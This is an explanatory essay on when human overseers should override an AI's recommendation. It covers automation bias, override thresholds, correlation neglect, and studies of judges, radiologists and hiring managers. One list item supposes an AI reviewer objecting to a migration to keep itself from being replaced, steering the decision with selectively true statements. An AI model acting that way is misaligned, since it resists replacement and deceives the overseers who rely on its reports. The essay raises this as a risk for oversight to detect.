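# When Human Overseers Should Override an AI's Recommendation

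## The decision an overseer faces when an AI objects

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening, and adds that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to take it. Much of this work consists of individual decisions about an AI's recommendations. The overseer, meaning the person with authority to accept or reject a recommendation, can follow it, find out more, or override it, which means deciding against it after seeing it.

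Suppose an engineer is about to approve a database migration that would move a company's customer records to a new system over a weekend, when few customers are online. The engineer has read the plan and thinks it is sound. On Friday afternoon, an AI that has reviewed the same plan objects, meaning that it recommends not going ahead. The engineer has until the evening to decide.

The example is invented, but both parts of it have real counterparts. Meta (2025) describes Diff Risk Score, a language model that predicts how likely a change to the company's code is to cause a failure in its live services. The British bank TSB moved its data to a new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, and online, telephone and mobile banking began to fail almost immediately, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA to former TSB Bank plc CIO*. The data moved successfully,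 but the new platform broke down, according to a Bank of England news release. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

### Four outcomes, two errors

The engineer can follow the objection or override it, and the objection can be right or wrong. It counts as right if the plan has a flaw serious enough that waiting would have been better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026) uses four labels that fit this case.

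| | The objection is right | The objection is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer follows it | Correct adherence: the company avoids a failure | Detrimental adherence: the company loses a weekend for nothing |
| The engineer overrides it | Detrimental overriding: the migration fails | Corrective overriding: the migration goes through |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the two errors over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a stricter definition, under which a person over-relies only by giving up a correct decision for the AI's wrong one. The two definitions agree in the engineer's case, because the engineer had already decided to go ahead. They differ for an overseer who has no opinion of the plan and signs whatever the AI recommends. Under the looser definition, that overseer over-relies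 every time the AI is wrong, but under the stricter one they never do, because they had no correct decision to give up.

It helps to separate the four outcomes, which are following good advice, following bad advice, rejecting good advice and rejecting bad advice, because a change that makes people follow an AI more often will usually increase both of the first two. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed each car from its photographs and from its specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. Agreement made them more likely to follow the AI's overall advice, although that advice was right 75% of the time either way. They followed more good advice and more bad advice, and got no better at telling them apart.

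Wrongly overriding an objection is also easier to detect than wrongly following one. The company may know by Sunday if the engineer overrode a correct objection. But if the engineer follows an incorrect objection, the migration does not run, and nobody learns that it would have worked unless someone later runs the same plan unchanged.

An engineer can follow an AI's recommendation to cancel with or without being convinced by it. The engineer might read the AI's reasons, find the flaw it identified, and cancel. Or the engineer might remain unconvinced but cancel anyway because the AI is usually right about such things. The second case is deference, which means accepting a recommendation because of its source.

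### Objections, recommendations to act and judgment calls

Following an objection is often the more reversible choice because it normally leaves things as they are. If the company postpones the migration, it can still migrate the next weekend. A migration that has gone ahead is hard to take back once customers have begun adding records to the new system. Had the AI instead recommended an action, such as migrating a week early because the old disks were failing, following that recommendation would have started something that someone might later have to undo.

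Postponing a change when an AI objects is often safe, but not always. If a company waits a week to replace old disks, the disks may fail in that time, or the supplier's contract may lapse. Each delay may be harmless by itself, but a year of them can leave the company with a system that nobody can repair. Many software firms face this problem when they impose code freezes, periods in which developers may not release changes. Meta credits its model for finding risky changes with helping it to eliminate major freezes, so that developers could release work they would once have had to hold back.

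It also matters whether the operation in question has already started. In a study for NASA in the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka asked students to imagine that they were supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. An emergency shutdown would dump thousands of gallons of water into the core and could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. Skitka reports in *Automation* that the students tended to side with whichever source called for the shutdown. In a parallel study about a car with a possible engine fault, they leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. Skitka reads the results as a bias towards action that depends on the risks. In both studies, though, stopping was also the precaution against the mechanical fault, so they cannot fully separate a preference for acting from a preference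 for caution. The two preferences would conflict over a migration that has not begun, because the cautious choice there is to wait.

Some recommendations concern questions with no right answer. Suppose the AI advises moving the smallest customers first, so that they bear the risk of early mistakes instead of the largest customers. Whether that is fair is a judgment call. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer, and cites earlier work suggesting that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. The four-outcome table does not apply to such cases, because its columns classify the AI as either right or wrong.

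Many objections combine a factual estimate with a value judgment. An AI that says "the risk of an outage is too high" is estimating the risk and also judging how much risk the company should accept. The engineer could agree with the estimate and reject the judgment without anyone having made a mistake.

### Why the engineer and the AI might disagree

At least five different situations could lie behind the same three words, "do not proceed".

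- The AI has noticed something. A script deletes a table that the monthly billing run still needs, in a file that the engineer skimmed.
- The engineer knows something. The AI objects that there is no recent backup, but the engineer made one that morning on a machine the AI has no access to.
- They want different things. Both expect a few hours of outage. The AI's instructions put uninterrupted service first, while the company would accept the outage to get away from its old supplier.
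- The AI has malfunctioned. It has reviewed last month's draft of the plan, or invented a dependency that does not exist.
- The AI is serving an aim of its own. The new system comes with a different AI reviewer, and the objection keeps the present one in place.

The first two are cases of private information, where one party has relevant facts that the other lacks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about which facts each party tends to have. It compared the answers of more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on the same questions. In a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, people caught misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media, while the model caught sabotage buried in routine operations, such as a wrong allocation amount, where the reviewer has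 to check each action against its specification. In another test, people noticed a chatbot steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, and the model detected suspicious links.

Reviewing a migration plan mostly involves checking steps against a specification, so an AI could quite plausibly notice something the engineer had missed. Across all the tests, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. But the participants were members of the public answering questions about material that was new to them. An engineer who has run the old system for years knows undocumented things about it, and the experiment had little opportunity to measure that kind of knowledge.

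Different sources of disagreement call for different responses. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreements about facts, plans, priorities and values. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. An overseer can settle the second case in the list by looking up the date of the backup, but cannot settle the third by looking up facts.

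Mirsky and colleagues also separate failures of reliability from strategic deception, a difference that matters when an engineer checks the AI's reasons. If the AI has read the wrong draft, its reasons will contain a false statement that the engineer can find by checking. An AI serving an aim of its own may make only true statements and still steer the decision, for example by reporting the new system's three real weaknesses and leaving out the old system's ten. Checking each stated reason would then turn up nothing wrong.

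### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists have described two opposing habits that people bring to this decision. The older term is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept in the 1990s in research on cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights in *Automation Bias*, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

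In one experiment that Skitka reports, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with a monitoring aid that they knew to be imperfect. All the students knew that their instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it. In later scenario studies, Skitka presented the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side, with the reliability of each, and the general preference for the computer disappeared. This suggests that the students in the flight tasks had mostly failed to look at their instruments.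 The engineer would make a commission error by cancelling because the AI objected, without opening the plan again. An omission error could have happened only if the AI had approved the plan and the engineer had then stopped looking for flaws.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than a human's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five studies in which people could tie a cash bonus to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The model was more accurate in all five. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model when predicting how well business students would do, and 90–97% more when ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, and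 this was broadly true even of those who had seen it beat the human. The paper compares this to a driver who shrugs off their own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake. An overseer may likewise lose confidence in an AI reviewer that raised a false alarm last month.

Neither habit is universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argued that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and pointed to the everyday use of search engines and film recommendations. People also make both errors with current systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied human teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

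### What a language model's written reasoning is

The AI in the example is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Many such models write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as natural-language traces that an AI agent produces as it works towards a goal. The engineer may see all of it, or only a short explanation that the model wrote afterwards.

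A model's written reasoning can shape its answer, since the model produces the answer with that text as input. But the text is not a record of the computation inside the network that selects each word. Written reasoning is faithful when it reports what actually produced the answer. Mirsky and colleagues note that a chain of thought can leave out factors that influenced the answer, and that a fluent rationale may still make people more willing to accept a recommendation. For example, the model might write a clear paragraph about a missing rollback step when it actually answered "do not proceed" because the plan resembled accounts of failed migrations in its training data. If the rollback step really is missing, the engineer has learned something useful about the plan but rather less about why the AI objected.

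## Estimating who is right and what each mistake costs

The engineer's decision on Friday evening depends mostly on how likely the plan is to have a serious flaw, given that the AI has objected, and on how the harm from running a flawed plan compares with the harm from dropping a sound one. The calculation is short, and most mistakes come from the numbers people put into it.

### The chance that the AI is right

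Suppose that an engineer and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that they make errors independently, so that the AI does no worse than usual on the questions the engineer gets wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the human's, each the same whether the true answer is yes or no. The AI is right and the engineer wrong with probability a(1 − h). The engineer is right and the AI wrong with probability h(1 − a). When two parties disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the chance that it is the AI is

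a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

With a = 0.9 and h = 0.8, the AI alone is right on 18 questions in every 100 and the engineer alone on 8. They disagree on those 26 questions, and the AI is right on 69% of them. A gap of ten percentage points in accuracy therefore gives the AI odds of better than two to one when they disagree. When both are highly accurate, a smaller gap can have a larger effect. For example, an AI that is right 99% of the time would be right in 84% of its disagreements with a person who is right 95% of the time.

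Serious flaws are rare, though, and that changes the answer. If the accuracies stay the same but only 5% of plans have a flaw, the AI is right only 11% of the time when it reports a flaw and the engineer sees none, and 98% of the time when the engineer reports a flaw and the AI sees none. The AI is still right in 69% of all disagreements, but that average is a poor guide for an engineer who knows which of them reported the flaw.

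### From an objection to the chance of a flaw

For the migration, it is better to use separate error rates for flawed and sound plans. Suppose 5% of the plans that engineers have read and thought sound have a serious flaw. The AI objects to 80% of these flawed plans and to 10% of the rest. Both the migration and these numbers are invented.

Out of 1,000 such plans, 50 are flawed and the AI objects to 40 of them. It also objects to 95 of the 950 sound plans. That makes 135 objections, of which 40 are right, so a plan the AI objects to has about a 30% chance of a serious flaw. If the AI does not object, the chance falls to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

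The 5% covers only plans that an engineer has already approved, so it already accounts for the engineer's approval of this one. An engineer who lowers the 30% because the plan looked fine when they first read it is counting the same evidence twice. A fresh review after the objection is new evidence. If it finds no flaws, that would lower the figure, and by more if the reviewer is good at finding them.

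### The override threshold

If the chance of a serious flaw, p, is 30%, the objection is probably wrong. That alone does not justify an override, because one error may be much worse than the other. Suppose going ahead with a flawed plan is 20 units worse than dropping it, and dropping a sound plan is 1 unit worse than going ahead. The expected loss is then 20p from going ahead and 1 − p from dropping the plan. These are equal when p = 1/21, or about 4.8%. This is the override threshold, below which going ahead has the lower expected loss. At 30%, the expected loss is about 6 units from going ahead and 0.7 from dropping the plan, so the engineer should follow the objection even though it is probably wrong.

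The rule is standard. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a radiologist, who should treat a patient when the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. For the engineer, that threshold is odds of 1 to 20.

For 1,000 plans, running every one would cost 1,000 units, since 50 would fail. Dropping every one would cost 950. Following the AI each time would cost 295: 200 for the ten flawed plans it missed and 95 for the sound plans the company dropped. The 5% starting rate is slightly above the threshold, so at these costs the company has reason to run a plan only if the AI has reviewed it and not objected.

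The AI's false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans it objects to, greatly affects how likely a plan is to be flawed when the AI objects. In the table, 5% of plans are still flawed and the AI still detects 80% of them.

| Share of sound plans the AI objects to | Objections per 1,000 plans | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Overriding is cheaper only if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
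| 2% | 59 | 68% | 0.5 times a dropped sound plan |
| 10% | 135 | 30% | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 325 | 12% | 7.1 times |
| 50% | 515 | 8% | 11.9 times |

If a failure is 20 times as bad as a dropped plan, the engineer should follow the AI's objection in every row, even where the AI objects to half of all sound plans. In this example, the engineer should not ignore an objection because several earlier ones were false alarms, although those false alarms would be a good reason to replace the AI.

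Changing the costs can reverse the decision. Suppose the old disks are failing, and waiting another week would cost 10 units instead of 1. The threshold becomes 10/30, or 33%, and the engineer should override at 30%. Repeated postponements also raise the threshold because their costs add up.

Engineers rarely know precisely how bad each mistake would be, but they often don't need to. If a failed migration might be 5 to 50 times as bad as a lost weekend, the threshold is between 2% and 17%. A 30% chance of a flaw is above that whole range, so a more careful estimate would not change the engineer's decision.

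### When the two share information

The disagreement formula assumed that the engineer and the AI make errors independently, but their errors can be correlated for several reasons. The engineer and the AI read the same plan, so if its author left out a dependency, both may miss it. Some plans are hard for any reviewer. The AI may have learned from the company's past reviews to miss the same problems its engineers miss. An engineer who sees the AI's answer before forming a view may also be influenced by it.

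Shared errors can also favour the AI in a disagreement. With the earlier accuracies of 90% for the AI and 80% for the engineer on an even question, both would be wrong 2% of the time if their errors were independent. If both are instead wrong 8% of the time, only the AI is wrong on 2% of questions, and only the engineer is wrong on 12%. The AI is then right in 86% of their disagreements instead of 69%. Their agreement becomes less reliable, since an answer they share is right 91% of the time instead of 97%.

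*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which agreement matters even more. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83.1% chance, but only if they reach their judgments from separate evidence. If the AI merely repeated the doctor's reading of the same scan, the chance would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who treated the flags as independent would overestimate it nearly thirteenfold.

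People who treat two sources as independent when both draw on the same evidence show what economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model its effect on a person who estimates some unknown quantity, such as how many hours a migration will keep customers offline. There is a large pool of clues. The person has seen some of them, the AI has seen some, and each forms an estimate by averaging its own. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had:

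λ = (clues that both have) / (clues that the AI has)

The clues behind the AI's estimate are all new to the person at λ = 0 and all already known to them at λ = 1. A person who knew λ and reasoned perfectly would remove the part of the AI's estimate that repeated their own clues and use the rest. On average, seeing the AI's estimate would never make such a person do worse. A person with correlation neglect weights the two estimates by their precision as if they were independent, and so counts the shared clues twice.

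Precision is the inverse of variance, so a more precise estimate tends to lie closer to the truth. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's own information, τA that of the AI's, and T the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τA)
- person with the AI's estimate, ignoring the overlap: 1/T + 2λτA/T²

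The term 2λτA/T² is the error that overlap adds, through both the AI's lack of new information and the person's double counting. The arrangement with the lowest error depends on λ and on how good the AI is. The table uses τ₀ = τH = 1, as Amin and colleagues do in their charts, so an AI with a precision of 1 is as well informed as the person.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
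|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the person already has less than half of the AI's information (λ < 1/2), even a weak AI helps. When λ is above 1/2, the person gains from the AI only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1), and a weaker AI does harm. Once λ passes 1/2 + τH / [2(τ₀ + τH)], which is 0.75 with these values, deciding together is never the best choice, and whichever of the two is better informed should decide alone.

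The harm can be small. With λ at 0.67 and an AI half as precise as the person, the expected error rises from 0.500 to 0.507. The conclusion that a good enough AI should eventually decide alone depends on people continuing to double-count, because if they combined the estimates correctly, the pair would always be at least as good as the AI alone. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real occupations to future work, so an overseer cannot yet look up its value for database migrations.

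The engineer can still estimate it roughly by finding out what the AI looked at. If it read only the plan, which the engineer also read, the engineer already has most of its information. An objection about a missing rollback step adds little if the engineer had already noticed the gap and allowed for it. If the AI also searched three years of incident reports that the engineer has never opened, its objection should count for more. Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays about the same as AI systems improve, as long as the systems use the same sources. The company could therefore help its engineers more by giving the AI access to different records than by buying a better AI to read the same plan. Amin and colleagues similarly suggest training AI systems to be good at predicting what people miss.

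### What radiologists did with an accurate AI

Agarwal and colleagues had already found this kind of double counting in an experiment first reported in 2023. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read X-rays in four ways: alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each chest condition. The researchers judged accuracy against the average assessment of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

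The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to clinical history, private information that the AI lacked, cut their average error by 4%. The researchers also calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's report would have beaten 86% of the radiologists.

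The average effect of the predictions was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the information correctly would have gained on average in every group.

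To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. In the model that fitted best, radiologists made two errors. First, they gave the AI too little weight. When its evidence should have led them to multiply the odds of disease by ten, they multiplied them by less than two. Second, they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the shared X-ray would have lowered them.

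Giving an AI too little weight cannot by itself explain the harm. A person who adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the best estimate than where they started. Ignoring the overlap can lead a person to adjust in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether radiologists were being cautious by reporting whichever probability was higher, their own or the AI's. That rule could not explain the cases where radiologists correctly lowered their estimates after seeing a confident AI prediction.

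The researchers conclude that for most patients, either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone. The experiment used an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about how people combine evidence may stay relevant for longer, but it may also depend on how the AI's advice is presented. CheXpert gave a probability without reasons, and radiologists couldn't tell which part of the image had produced it. An engineer who receives a written objection can at least look for the step it refers to. Even so, experience may not protect engineers from combining evidence poorly. In follow-up work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI, but a realistic view of one's own accuracy did predict larger gains.

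### Where accuracy figures come from

All of these calculations require accuracy figures, and the published ones come from particular tasks. Forecasting is among the better sources, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with AI forecasting programs, or bots. As a team, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. An overseer who relied on the 2025 comparison would have badly underrated the bots of 2026.

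Wilson's results also depend on which bots and people one compares. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and in the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. It is fair to say that the top ten bots working as a team are as good as the best human forecasters, but a typical bot is not, and that comparison doesn't cover people who are not professional forecasters.

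Other comparisons support the same conclusion, though it is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concerns a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the conclusion. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas the company's own forecasters held steady in one case and were right. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, and the large lead for human professionals that it cites from Metaculus had nearly disappeared by the spring of 2026. But its point about markets is an example of overlap, because a person who has already seen the market price learns little from an AI forecast that mostly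 repeats it.

The engineer's question is also conditional, unlike most tournament questions. An objection to a plan depends on a forecast like "if the company migrates this weekend, the service will fail." Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters match or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and asks how far that success carries over to conditional questions, such as how a particular result would affect the chance of a market crash. A good record on unconditional questions is some evidence of skill at conditional ones, but accuracy on the two may differ.

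A medical comparison shows a much wider gap. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

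The disagreement formula gives different results depending on which of these comparisons is used. Because a diagnosis is not a yes-or-no question, the AI and the physician can disagree and both be wrong, so the formula applies only to cases in which exactly one of them is right. If errors are independent, the AI would be right in 95% of such cases against physicians without references, in 90% against physicians with them, and in 82% on the emergency cases. A hospital that used the 95% figure to guide overrides in its emergency department would underestimate how often its doctors are right in these cases.

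None of the three figures comes from a working hospital. According to EconoTimes, the cases were simulations, the physicians worked individually without specialist teams, and the study did not measure what happened to patients. A doctor at a bedside can see and question the patient, and may know things missing from a written case. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians seeing the same patients, which should give figures closer to the ones an overseer needs.

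The engineer would need equivalent figures for migrations, showing how often this AI objects to flawed plans and to sound ones, at this company, among plans an engineer has already approved. The last condition matters because an AI might detect 80% of all flawed plans but only 40% of those that got past an engineer, since both find the obvious flaws. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, an objection would then mean a 17% chance of a flaw, not 30%. If a failure were 20 times as bad as a lost weekend, the engineer should still follow the objection. If it were only 4 times as bad, the drop from 30% to 17% would change the right answer from following the objection to overriding it.

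### Averages and the cases in dispute

Even accuracy figures from the right task are averages over all cases, and the cases where the AI and the human disagree are not typical. Suppose an AI and an engineer each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about migration plans, and the AI is again right on 90% of them and the engineer on 80%. Suppose also that 100 of the questions depend on an undocumented fact about the old system. On those, the AI does no better than chance, at 50%, and the engineer is right 96% of the time. On the other 900, the AI is right about 94% of the time and the engineer about 78%.

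If errors are independent within each group, the AI is right in 68% of all disagreements, almost exactly what the simple formula predicts. But on the 100 questions about the old system, the AI is right in only 2 of the 50 disagreements, so an engineer who always deferred to it because it is more accurate overall would give up 48 correct answers. An engineer who could recognise those 100 questions and overrode the AI only on them would answer more questions correctly than either party alone.

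They are hard to recognise, since an engineer who is simply wrong may also feel that this case is special. It helps if the engineer can name the fact the AI lacks and say which way its absence would push the AI's answer. Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom* describes research on petrol stations where a manager can do both. A pricing algorithm without access to competitors' prices sets its own as if it had no competitors, so it tends to err by pricing too high. Ningyuan Chen, one of the researchers, proposes using the algorithm's price or the market average, whichever is lower. A manager who is no better than the algorithm at judging prices can still correct it by having information it lacks and knowing how that information would change its answer.

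The engineer who made a backup on Friday morning is in the same position if the AI's only objection is that no recent backup exists. The missing fact explains the whole objection, so the AI's overall accuracy hardly matters. An engineer who knows only that the old system "has its quirks" does not know whether those quirks make the migration safer or more dangerous, so he or she has no comparable reason to move away from 30%.

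## Whether human overrides have improved decisions, and how to measure it

People may override an AI because they know a specific fact that it lacks, like the engineer's backup, or only because they have a vague sense that this case is different. Studies of judges, hiring managers, child-welfare workers and doctors give some idea of which is more common. People who overrode a machine's recommendation usually did worse than if they had followed it, though some groups did better. Most of the machines were scoring formulas or image classifiers that gave no reasons, so the results are better evidence of how people use overrides than of how often a current language model is right.

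### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

The most careful measurement comes from bail hearings in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge may consider only the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, then recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these cases, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

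It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, and they agree on 70 of those releases. Of the judge's 80, 12 commit misconduct, including 10 of the shared 70, so the judge's misconduct rate is 15%. The algorithm would also have released ten people whom the judge jailed. Its misconduct rate would have been 12.5% if all ten had behaved well and 25% if all ten had misbehaved, so we can't tell from the records which of them chose better. When Angelova and colleagues applied only best-case and worst-case assumptions about jailed defendants to real data, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

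They narrowed that range by using the court's rota. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on shift, so judges working similar shifts see similar defendants. But some judges released only about 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. When a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have jailed, the court learns how such people behave. If one judge released everybody below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those defendants would show what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same group. Not every group had such a judge, so the researchers plotted misconduct rates against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of risk scores.

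The researchers also had to separate poor predictions from a different tolerance for risk. A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is dangerous and still release more people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did, but was more lenient, would score the same as the algorithm.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is less certain (its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90%). Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone,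 which implies that the defendants they jailed were less risky on average than those they released.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so luck does not seem to explain the differences between them.

The comparison assumes that judges were trying to do only what the law told them to. A judge who released a risky defendant because the defendant had children at home would count as making a mistake. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm would have done better than 95% of judges.

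### What the better judges did differently

The researchers compared judges who were very likely doing worse than the algorithm with the rest, to see what set the better judges apart. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points, and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

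The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the additional information was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

Some of these facts were in the report that each judge received before the hearing. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release defendants whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to other people, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges to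 mental health, substance abuse and money.

The weaker judges also reacted to news that had little to do with the case in front of them. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no measurable change. An engineer who cancels a sound migration because an unrelated system failed last week reacts in much the same way.

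### Private information in hiring, child welfare and cancer care

Hiring managers usually have plenty of private information about applicants, because they read applications and conduct interviews. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was very costly for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training. After a firm introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

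The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant instead of a higher-rated one. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job tenures about 6% to 7% shorter for the workers hired, even among managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made the most should have hired the best workers. In the firms that also recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not make up for the shorter tenures by hiring more productive workers.

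Firms never learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, the same problem that arises with bail. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this by studying applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that chance could explain.

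This is weaker evidence than the bail study because the firms did not assign managers to applicants at random. The data also show hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. This should happen less often in groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, and the main result held in those groups. The managers also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to find out which of their exceptions had been mistakes.

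Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their discretion better, at least when their software was wrong. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records, but a fault in the system made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen, using data on 11,802 referrals.

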